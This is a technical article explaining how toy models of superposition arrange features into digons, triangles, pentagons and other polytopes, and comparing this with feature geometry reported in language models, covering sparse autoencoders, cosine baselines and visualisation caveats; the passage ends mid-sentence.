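# Polytope geometry predicted by toy models of superposition and the feature geometry found in language models

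## Features, directions and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study what trained networks compute internally, and try to work out what these numbers represent. Some treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions and study how the things a network detects are arranged there. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained networks so small that they could see the whole arrangement, and found regular shapes. Later studies of full-size language models also found shapes, but mostly different ones. Comparing the two sets of results requires some vocabulary and care about how shapes are measured in thousands of dimensions.

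### Activation vectors and feature directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn updates these vectors, mixing in information from the surrounding text. The vector at a given token and layer is called an activation vector, and how many numbers it contains is the model's width, or number of dimensions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists a width of 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 for the open models LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

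A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this is a month name" or "this text is in French", but it is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions without firmly committing to any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before we do. The third, which they work with, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron, though they acknowledge that this is slightly circular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a broad definition like the first, in which a feature is any function that gives every text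 a number, whether or not a model represents it. The choice of definition matters for geometry because any shape is the shape of a set of features, which the researcher has to choose.

A feature direction is the vector in activation space along which a network represents a feature. If every feature has one, the activation vector h is a weighted sum,

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …,

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is that feature's value on the current input, zero if the feature is absent. Word vectors supplied the best-known early evidence: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if a single direction carried gender.

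The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features in this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the circle of weekdays. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable, and the evidence for it can depend on how the researcher words the feature. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are weighted sums fitted to read a feature off the activations, distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 percent on the same network.

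The way a typical layer computes gives a reason to expect features to be stored as directions. The layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, so the next layer needs only one step to extract a feature stored as a direction. Extracting a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal (perpendicular) directions, and language seems to need far more features than that. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, in addition to abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal.

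The drawback of this is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose an arrow of length one pointing east represents "month name" and another pointing north represents "French". To read a feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the activation extends along the arrow. A French text without month names gives an activation of length one pointing north. The readout is one for "French" and zero for "month name", and both are correct.

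A third feature, "legal text", has no perpendicular direction left on the sheet. If its arrow points northeast, an English contract that mentions no months produces false readings of 0.71 for both "month name" and "French", which is called interference. If the arrow points southwest, the false readings are −0.71, and the ReLU function, a common component of networks, removes them by replacing negative numbers with zero. Garg and colleagues call the first case positive interference and the second negative interference. Negative interference still reduces correct readings when two features occur together. In a French contract, the northern and southwestern arrows partly cancel, so the readings for "French" and "legal text" both drop from 1 to 0.29.

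How often that happens depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active. If "French" and "legal text" each occur independently on one input in a hundred, they occur together on one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues give the example that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and are not part of a clause describing music. If most features are similarly sparse, a network can gain more by using superposition to represent an extra feature than it loses to occasional interference.

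The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional space has room for far more of them than the sheet of paper. Garg and colleagues proved that if a network must read every feature by a fixed weighted sum, and at most k of m possible features are active at once, a width of order k² log m is enough to read them all with small error. Almost that much is also necessary. Adding rarely used features therefore requires little extra width, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the width required.

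They also distinguish the vector a network uses to write a feature from the vector it uses to read it. The drawing shows these as one vector, but they can differ. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are at an oblique angle, yet the network can read both features perfectly because the vector that reads each feature is perpendicular to the direction of the other. Using separate vectors cannot remove all interference when there are more features than dimensions, but it means that overlap between two feature directions in a language model does not necessarily cause interference. In the toy model, overlap does cause interference because Elhage and colleagues used the same vectors for writing and reading.

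### Measuring a shape in thousands of dimensions

Cosine similarity, the standard measure of the angle between two vectors, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees.

For a whole set of feature directions, researchers compute the Gram matrix, the table of all pairwise dot products. With the third arrow pointing southwest, the drawing gives:

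| | month name | French | legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| month name | 1 | 0 | −0.71 |
| French | 0 | 1 | −0.71 |
| legal text | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Rotating a set of feature vectors together changes their coordinates but not their dot products, which are the entries of the Gram matrix. This matrix determines the shape the vectors form, up to rotation and reflection. Each of the toy model's polytopes has its own recognisable pattern of entries.

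A measured cosine should be compared with the cosines that random vectors produce. For two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first axis lies along one vector. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a coordinate has a typical size of 1/√d. In two dimensions this is 0.71, so random vectors overlap heavily. For d = 4,096 it is about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same baseline and uses three times the typical size as its threshold for a meaningful cosine. In 4,096 dimensions that threshold is 0.047, so more than 99 percent of random pairs lie within three degrees of a right angle.

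Near-orthogonality in a large model is therefore weak evidence of structure. Lee and colleagues make this objection to claims that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, since random concepts do too. A cosine of 0.3 may look unremarkable, but at this width it is about nineteen standard deviations from the mean for random directions. A threshold of three standard deviations is less reliable when many pairs are searched, because 10,000 random directions form about 50 million pairs, and about 135,000 of those would pass it by chance.

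Vectors in real models are not always centered on zero, either. Luisto computed the cosines between all the input token vectors of GPT-2 and found a mean of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A mean that high implies that nearly all the vectors share a component. Unless researchers remove it, every token will appear related to every other.

Liu and colleagues found some of the better evidence for superposition in the vectors that four families of language models use to score possible next tokens. The mean squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as the model width d grew, which fits a crowded space with small overlaps. But random directions follow the same law, so the result supports superposition but not any particular geometric shape.

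Plots are the other way to look for shape, but they lose information that the Gram matrix keeps. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional projection. Because the projection is linear, a circle lying in one plane can keep its shape if that plane carries most of the variation. Points that differ only in the discarded dimensions overlap. Chari and Pachter (2023) warn in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that when all the points are equally far apart, a PCA plot amounts to a random projection and shows "mirages of structure". This applies to the corners of a regular simplex, one of the shapes reported in language models, because they are all equally far apart.

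UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is a nonlinear method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then places the points on a plane so that linked ones stay close. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's thirty nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions. Of the cells that appeared in either list, on average less than 30 percent appeared in both. UMAP can also distort the sizes of clusters. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) ran it on two clusters, one ten times as wide as the other, and the plot showed two clusters of similar size and density. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, a reply to Chari and Pachter, found that UMAP separates known cell types much better than two-dimensional PCA does, and argued that preserving distances is the wrong test. Both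 sides can be right, because a plot can separate groups well without preserving distances. A UMAP plot can therefore suggest that features fall into groups, but it can't be used to measure the angles between them, and the toy model's predictions are about angles.

### Finding the features of a real model

All of these measurements require a list of feature directions. In a toy model, the researcher has this list because they invented the features and fed them in. A language model learns from text, and no one knows its true list of features, or whether a single correct list exists.

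The usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction in the dictionary, called a dictionary feature. Standard training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Google's Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the model's width.

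It is doubtful that dictionary features match the features a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all from the most frequent features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. On real language models, autoencoders with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), found that only about 30 percent of features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

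Something the language model learned does shape an autoencoder's dictionary, even if the dictionary's entries are not the model's own features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured the average interference that remains under the best linear readout, relative to the minimum possible for that many directions in that many dimensions. Random directions came within 0.05 percent of the minimum. All 24 released autoencoder dictionaries they examined had more interference than the same number of random directions. The excess almost vanished when they trained autoencoders on a copy of a model with random, untrained weights.

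### The shapes predicted and the shapes reported

As Elhage and colleagues made the features in their toy networks sparser, the networks arranged them as digons (opposite pairs), triangles, pentagons and other uniform polytopes, shapes whose corners all have the same surroundings. They found some of this "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was peculiar to the toy models. Researchers working on language models have since reported circles for weekdays and months, simplices for sets of categories, perpendicular directions for the levels of a hierarchy, and clusters of related features. Some shapes fit both lists, since a triangle is a simplex, but the corners of a toy polytope are unrelated features that share a few dimensions because the network has fewer dimensions than features, whereas the points on a weekday circle are related in meaning. The toy result might depend on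 assumptions that don't hold for language, superposition might be an incomplete account of how models store information, or language models might contain the polytopes but current methods miss them. Which of these is true determines how far we should trust geometric results from small networks as a guide to large ones.

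## How the toy model arrives at digons, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found the polytopes in a network with a single weight matrix, which they trained on synthetic data. When the features are equally sparse, equally important and independent of one another, the shapes are clean, and we can explain with few gaps how the training objective leads to the pentagon. Features that differ, or that tend to occur together, distort the shapes.

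### The network and its task

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The network compresses this list into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstructs the original as well as it can:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, so Wx is the weighted sum of feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads all the features at once, and WᵀW is the Gram matrix of the feature directions. The bias b adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU then sets negative readings to zero. If only feature i is active, with value xᵢ, the reading for another feature j before the ReLU is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢ + bⱼ, while the correct output is zero because feature j is inactive.

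Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² weighted by an importance Iᵢ and summed over all features and inputs. For identical features, every Iᵢ is 1. The loss has no term for angles or shapes, so geometry matters only because overlaps between feature directions cause errors.

### Why a linear network gains nothing from superposition

Without the ReLU, the network is linear. A suitable bias then takes care of the features' average values, and the rest of the loss is proportional to

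Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ. Elhage and colleagues, who adapted this formula from earlier work on linear networks, call the first sum feature benefit. It shrinks as each feature's vector approaches length one. The second sum is interference. Sparsity changes only the constant in front of the formula, so the best W is the same for rare features as for common ones.

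With two features and one dimension, ignoring one feature gives a loss of 1. A digon, with W = [1, −1], represents both features fully but has a loss of 2, because the overlap of −1 counts once for each feature. Shrinking both vectors to a length of 0.71 lowers the digon's loss to 1, which is no better than ignoring a feature.

The same holds for any number of features, n. The formula adds up the squared differences between the entries of WᵀW and those of the identity matrix, which WᵀW would equal if the n feature vectors were perpendicular and had unit length. Because these vectors have only m dimensions, at least n − m of the eigenvalues of WᵀW (the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular axes) are zero, and each zero adds 1 to the total. The loss can therefore never fall below n − m, which a network reaches by storing m features at right angles and ignoring the others.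 *The Persian Rug* (2024), a study of a related autoencoder, also notes that the loss falls only in proportion to the number of dimensions in the linear version, but much faster with the ReLU.

### One active feature at a time

With the ReLU back in place, Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active:

L = SⁿL₀ + Sⁿ⁻¹(1 − S)L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ.

Here L₁ collects the losses on inputs with exactly one active feature, L₂ those with two, and so on. At high sparsity the early terms dominate. If five features are each active on 5 percent of inputs, then 77 percent of inputs have no active feature, 20 percent have one, and only 2 percent have more. The empty inputs do no more than penalise positive biases, so the one-active term largely determines the geometry. For a feature with value 1, it is

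Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

This looks like the linear formula, but the interference now passes through a ReLU, which sets it to zero when the overlap is negative. With one feature active and zero bias, an overlap of −0.5 therefore adds nothing to the ReLU network's loss, while in a linear network it adds as much as an overlap of 0.5.

Suppose now that each feature vector has length one or zero, and that all biases are zero. The first sum is then constant, and the second depends only on the angles between the vectors of length one. Elhage and colleagues compare this with the Thomson problem, which is to find the arrangement of electrons on the surface of a sphere that minimises their mutual repulsion. Here the vectors of length one are points on a sphere in m dimensions, and ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² stands in for the repulsion. The analogy is loose because electrons repel each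 other at any distance, whereas this repulsion is zero once two points are at least a right angle apart.

That cut-off limits how many features can fit without adding to the loss. By a standard result in geometry, a space of m dimensions has room for at most 2m vectors with no two less than 90 degrees apart, and reaching 2m requires m digons at right angles to one another. Any smaller set that meets the condition splits into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and a group that spans k dimensions has either k or k + 1 members. A group with k + 1 members is a digon in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. The shapes that add no loss are therefore simplices, though nothing so far requires them to be regular.

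### What a digon and a triangle lose

The network recovers the features in a digon without error as long as only one of them is active. When both are active, it stores only the difference between them, h = x₁ − x₂. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.3 produce outputs of 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. If the values are equal, they cancel, and the network cannot distinguish the input from one in which neither feature is active.

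*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the digon with storing only one of the two features, in the simpler case where each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. The digon has an average loss of 2p², because it makes two errors whenever both features are active. Storing one feature and always reading the other as zero has an average loss of p. The digon's loss is therefore lower whenever p is below one half, and fifty times lower at p = 0.01. This advantage depends on the ReLU. The paper shows that the best linear readout of the same digon accounts for exactly half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

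Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. As these varied, the outcome changed abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in a digon. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly, and the best arrangement changes where the losses cross.

In a triangle, the three unit vectors are 120 degrees apart and each pair has an overlap of −0.5. One active feature gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, giving red, green and blue one direction each. Yellow, which is full red plus full green, comes out of the ReLU as 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the right two colours at half strength. When all three colours are present, information is lost because equal amounts of them cancel.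 For example, a dark red (one-third red) lands on the same point as a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue.

A triangle represents three features in two dimensions, and the only combination it cannot store is equal amounts of all three. For sparse features, that combination matters least because all three are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about regular simplices of any size, which they call in some sense the "minimal possible superposition".

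Inputs with two active features also help to explain why the triangles are regular. When only one feature is active, an uneven triangle produces no more error than an equilateral one, provided no angle between its vectors is less than 90 degrees. When two are active, which is rarer, the overlap between their vectors lowers both readings, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of the overlap. Shi and colleagues give n(n − m)/m as a lower bound on the total squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions. For three vectors in a plane, the bound is 1.5, and the equilateral triangle is the only triangle without positive overlaps that reaches it.

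### What a pentagon costs

With more than 2m features in m dimensions, some overlaps have to be positive. If five unit vectors are spread evenly around a plane, each is 72 degrees from its two neighbours, an overlap of 0.309, and 144 degrees from the other two, an overlap of −0.809. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but each active feature still gives both its neighbours a false reading of 0.309.

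A bias of −0.309 would remove these too. It would also take 0.309 off every correct reading and erase weak activations entirely. Lengthening the vectors restores the strong readings, but it increases the overlaps as well, so the best pentagon is a compromise. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found it by deriving an exact formula for the loss in the limit where every input has one active feature. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points in two dimensions, meaning that the loss is level there and gradient descent has no slope to follow. (Their four-cornered polygon is a pair of perpendicular digons.)

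Chen and colleagues' best pentagon has vectors of length 1.170 and a bias of −0.282. It reconstructs a feature at full strength as 1.09, gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.14, and outputs zero for any activation below about 0.21. For five features in two dimensions, their formula gives the pentagon a loss of 0.016. Two digons have a loss of 0.057, nearly all of it from the fifth feature, which they leave out.

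Pentagons need greater sparsity than digons because a digon makes errors only when both its features are active, while a pentagon also makes small errors when only one feature is active and has more features that can interfere with each other. The opening demonstration in Elhage and colleagues' paper has five features of declining importance in two dimensions. The network stored two features at right angles when the data were dense, four as two digons at 80 percent sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90 percent.

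Training does not always find the shape with the lowest loss. For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.048 for a hexagon and 0.069 for a pentagon that omits one feature. Yet they never saw gradient descent move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although it often lingered at digons and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues also report that their networks do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. With only two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

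### Feature dimensionality

Plotting the vectors works in two dimensions but not in thirty. To detect shapes in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)².

Ŵᵢ is the vector Wᵢ rescaled to length one. The denominator projects every feature vector, including Wᵢ itself, onto that direction and adds up the squares. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has 0. For the basic shapes, with vectors of length one, the calculation is short:

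| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Denominator | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5, twice | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.333, three times | 1 + 3 × 0.111 = 1.333 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309, twice; −0.809, twice | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5 | 2/5 |

In every row, the dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Lengthening all of a shape's vectors equally does not change it, so the enlarged pentagon of Chen and colleagues also has a dimensionality of 2/5.

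### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

In the main experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 400 identical features and 30 dimensions and varied only the sparsity. They first calculated the average number of dimensions per represented feature by dividing 30 by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, which is roughly the number of features the network represents. As sparsity rose, this ratio levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2, where it stayed over a wide range of sparsities, rather than falling smoothly.

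At the plateau of 1/2, the network represents only about 60 of the 400 features, in 30 digons. Sixty is the largest number of vectors that fit in 30 dimensions without a positive overlap between any two. Storing a sixty-first feature causes false readings even on inputs with a single active feature, which would explain why the plateau is so wide.

The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for ignored features. The first four match the shapes in the table. The value 3/8 corresponds to the square antiprism, eight points in three dimensions that form a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. This shape is also the solution of the Thomson problem for eight electrons.

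The Thomson solution for five electrons is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. If its five corners shared three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found no cluster there. They found features at 2/3 together with features at 1/2, because the equator and the axis through the poles are perpendicular, which makes the bipyramid a triangle (2/3) plus a digon (1/2). Similarly, a pentagonal bipyramid is a pentagon plus a digon, and an octahedron is three digons. Geometers call such a combination a tegum product. The network may fill its thirty-dimensional space with small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, which would explain why shapes from one, two and three dimensions keep appearing there.

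These blocks also make it reasonable for the derivation to consider only inputs with one active feature. If each of 400 features is active on 1 percent of inputs, an average input has four active features, and only about 7 percent of inputs have exactly one. But features in different blocks do not interfere, so an active feature in a digon is at risk only if its partner is active too, which happens 1 percent of the time. When a feature in a small block is active, it is usually the only active one in that block. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the toy model may favour perpendicular blocks because simultaneous interference from many features could be very damaging.

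Other groups quickly reproduced these results. In comments published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports replicating the plot with the two plateaus, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI report replicating the clusters of dimensionality "with very little fuss". Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the simpler experiments and solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the bias. He found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are important and not very sparse, their vectors can point in the same direction, each with a length of about 0.71, so that the network merges them. The replicators wrote their own code from a description in an early draft, so a programming error is unlikely to have produced the shapes. However, they repeated the same toy experiments, so their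 results don't show whether other networks form polytopes.

The clusters are sharper under some conditions than others. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, say that cleaner shapes often emerge when more features compete for the available dimensions, especially at high sparsity, and that longer training also seems to help.

### Why the shapes occupy perpendicular blocks

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions when the network packs its features efficiently. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity and prove that the total can never exceed the number of dimensions. They also prove that a network reaches this maximum only if its features divide into mutually perpendicular blocks and the vectors in each block form a tight frame. A set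 of vectors is a tight frame if the sum of their squared projections onto a line through the origin is the same for every such line. Regular polygons and regular simplices are examples.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion by another route and tested whether trained networks meet the condition. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, at 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions and 50 sparsity levels from 0 to 99 percent. In nearly all of them, the features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, which they call capacity saturation.

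The proof starts from the matrix F = WWᵀ. For any unit vector u, uᵀFu is the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors onto u, which measures how crowded that direction is. F has m perpendicular axes, each with a crowding value λ, and axes with the same λ span an eigenspace. A feature vector may lie inside one eigenspace or extend across several. Its dimensionality is its squared length divided by a weighted average of λ, where each eigenspace's weight is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in it.

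A second quantity, the leverage score, is the squared length multiplied by the average of 1/λ. The average of 1/λ is at least as large as 1 divided by the average of λ, and the two are equal only if the vector lies in a single eigenspace, so a feature's dimensionality cannot exceed its leverage score. The leverage scores of all the features add up to the number of dimensions in use. If the dimensionalities add up to the same number, each one must equal its leverage score, and every feature must lie in a single eigenspace. Different eigenspaces of F are perpendicular, so features in different ones cannot interfere. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had already noted the link with leverage scores in a comment on the 2022 paper.

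The theorem explains why a triangle and a digon in the same network are perpendicular, since λ is 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the digon, but it doesn't explain why digons form. At the plateau of 1/2, all 30 digons have a λ of 2, so all 60 features lie in one eigenspace that fills the whole space. The theorem then requires only that the 60 vectors form a tight frame, and many other arrangements also do. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a tight frame fixes the shape only for simplices, and that a cube and a square antiprism both satisfy the condition.

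Scherlis and colleagues give an example of saturation without small polytopes. Their toy network squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and has to compute a weighted sum of squares. It also uses all its capacity, but it puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block with no regular shape. A ReLU readout does not strictly need small blocks either. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for features that are either on or off, the toy model's readout with a suitable bias can identify the active ones with high probability if the vectors form a nearly tight frame with only small overlaps. Every vector in such a frame may overlap slightly with every other. This works for up to order m/log n active features.

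Saturation therefore explains why blocks with different λ are perpendicular, and the free negative overlap explains the digons and simplices inside them. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small blocks have a further advantage. In a single large tight frame, the length of each vector determines its capacity, whereas a network with many blocks can rescale each block separately, which seems to help lower the toy model's loss.

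Saturation is still only an observation, and Ivanov and colleagues have checked it only in toy models. Even there, it is slightly less exact at high sparsity, where a few features extend across several eigenspaces. Their explanation of why the blocks persist during training is still a hypothesis.

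## The view that the shapes belong to the toy model's assumptions

The simplest explanation for why the feature geometry in language models differs from the toy models' polytopes is that the polytopes were a special case. On this view, the general finding of "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) was that networks represent more sparse features in a layer than it has dimensions. The features form polytopes when they are all independent, equally common and equally important, and the network has to reconstruct each of them.

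Elhage and colleagues came close to this view. They found some of the geometry "too elegant to be true", and although they expected superposition to carry over to real networks, they called their results on geometry and training "much more uncertain". They also thought that features in real networks would almost certainly be unequal, and said they were far from a full theory of that case.

The evidence from real networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" concerns individual neurons (the separate entries of an activation vector), not the angles between feature directions. Many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated features, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to only one. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of neurons that respond to several features grows with depth, which fits the toy models if later layers detect rarer things. These observations support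 superposition, but they would look the same whether or not the features formed polytopes.

### Features of unequal frequency and importance

Elhage and colleagues tested how much feature frequencies can differ before a pentagon stops being the best arrangement. They stored five features in two dimensions, each active on 5 percent of inputs, and then varied the frequency of one. The other four vectors moved away from it as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best network stored the other four as two digons and ignored it.

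Feature frequencies in language can differ by much more than a factor of 2.5. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models contain information about several of their paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million, while a feature such as "this is a plural noun" is active in most sentences. A regular pentagon would need five features of similar frequency in the same plane. This is possible in a network with very many features, and Scherlis and colleagues note that features of similar importance were more likely to share dimensions in the original toy networks. But a five-feature experiment doesn't show that training would sort a large network's features into such groups.

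Digons are more robust to differences between features. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored 20 features in five dimensions, with importance declining steadily so that the first feature was almost 900 times as important as the last. As sparsity rose, digons still appeared, at first among the less important features, and other shapes followed. A short calculation suggests why digons persist. If two independent features are active with probabilities p and q and have random values between 0 and 1, a digon with vectors of length one and no bias has an average loss of pq/3. Ignoring the rarer feature, whose probability is q, gives an average loss of q/3, which is larger however rare that feature is.

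Unequal importance matters more than unequal frequency here. If the second feature is a hundredth as important as the first, the digon is better only when the first is active on fewer than about 2 percent of inputs. Many features of language are probably that rare, so inequality is only a weak reason not to expect digons in a language model, though it is a good reason not to expect pentagons.

### Features that occur together, and features that never do

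Features of language are also far from independent. Elhage and colleagues simulated two extreme cases of dependence. In a correlated set, all the features switch on and off together, as fur, ears and eyes tend to in pictures of animals, but each active feature takes its own random value. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

The effect is easiest to calculate for two equally important features in one dimension, each active with probability p. The network can store them as a digon, store one and ignore the other, or merge them as in McGrath's solution, so that it stores their sum and reads half of the total for each. With no bias, the average losses are:

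| How the features occur | Digon | Ignore one | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | p²/3 | p/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Never together | 0 | p/3 | p/3 |
| Always together | p/3 | p/3 | p/12 |

A digon causes no error for features that never occur together, however common they are. For two features that always occur together, a digon is no better than ignoring one of them, and merging the two leaves only a quarter as much error.

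The trained networks of Elhage and colleagues behaved accordingly. Given two anti-correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, they placed the members of each pair opposite each other. Given two correlated pairs, they placed the members of each pair at right angles, so the feature opposite each one came from the other pair. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports the same opposite placement for anti-correlated features that were active on half of the inputs, and so were hardly sparse.

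Three correlated pairs cannot fit at right angles in two dimensions, so the networks placed the members of each pair side by side. The six vectors formed a hexagon, which six independent features did not. The bias may explain why the members of each pair were side by side rather than further apart. Correlated features with a positive overlap inflate each other's readings, and a negative bias can remove the average excess without causing errors on empty inputs. If the overlap is negative, the readings are too low, and a positive bias large enough to correct them would also cause false readings when the features were absent.

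Elhage and colleagues also found a strong tendency toward right angles in a larger network, which they trained on two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The features within each set were nearly perpendicular to one another, so almost all the overlap was between sets. They call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If language models have such a basis too, the features active in one kind of text would barely interfere with one another, and researchers could reasonably use PCA on that text alone.

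Correlated features can still form polytopes, however. With two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, training often produced an octahedron in which each of the three digons joined a feature from one set to a feature from the other. The correlation determined which features shared a digon.

### From a hexagon to principal components

Elhage and colleagues then took the three correlated pairs in two dimensions and varied how often each pair was active:

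| Share of inputs on which a pair is active | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |
| About 5–15% | One pair merged |
| About 15–20% | Two pairs merged |
| About 25–50% | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 50% | Close to the PCA solution |

A merged pair shares one direction, which represents the pair's principal component (a + b)/√2, where a and b are the values of the two features. The difference between them is lost. When pairs are rarely active, two pairs are seldom active at once, so the network can keep all six features separate in the plane with little interference. As pairs become active more often, they interfere with each other more often, and the network does better by discarding the difference within each pair so that the plane holds fewer directions.

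The toy model produces polytopes when features are independent and sparse, principal components when they are correlated and common enough, and mixtures in between. Finding that a few principal components describe a group of related features in a language model therefore contradicts only the prediction for independent, sparse features, not the toy model itself.

### Other tasks, losses and activation functions

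The shapes also depend on what the network has to do. The toy network of Scherlis and colleagues, which forms one large irregular block, has to output the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature xᵢ. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, its average loss is

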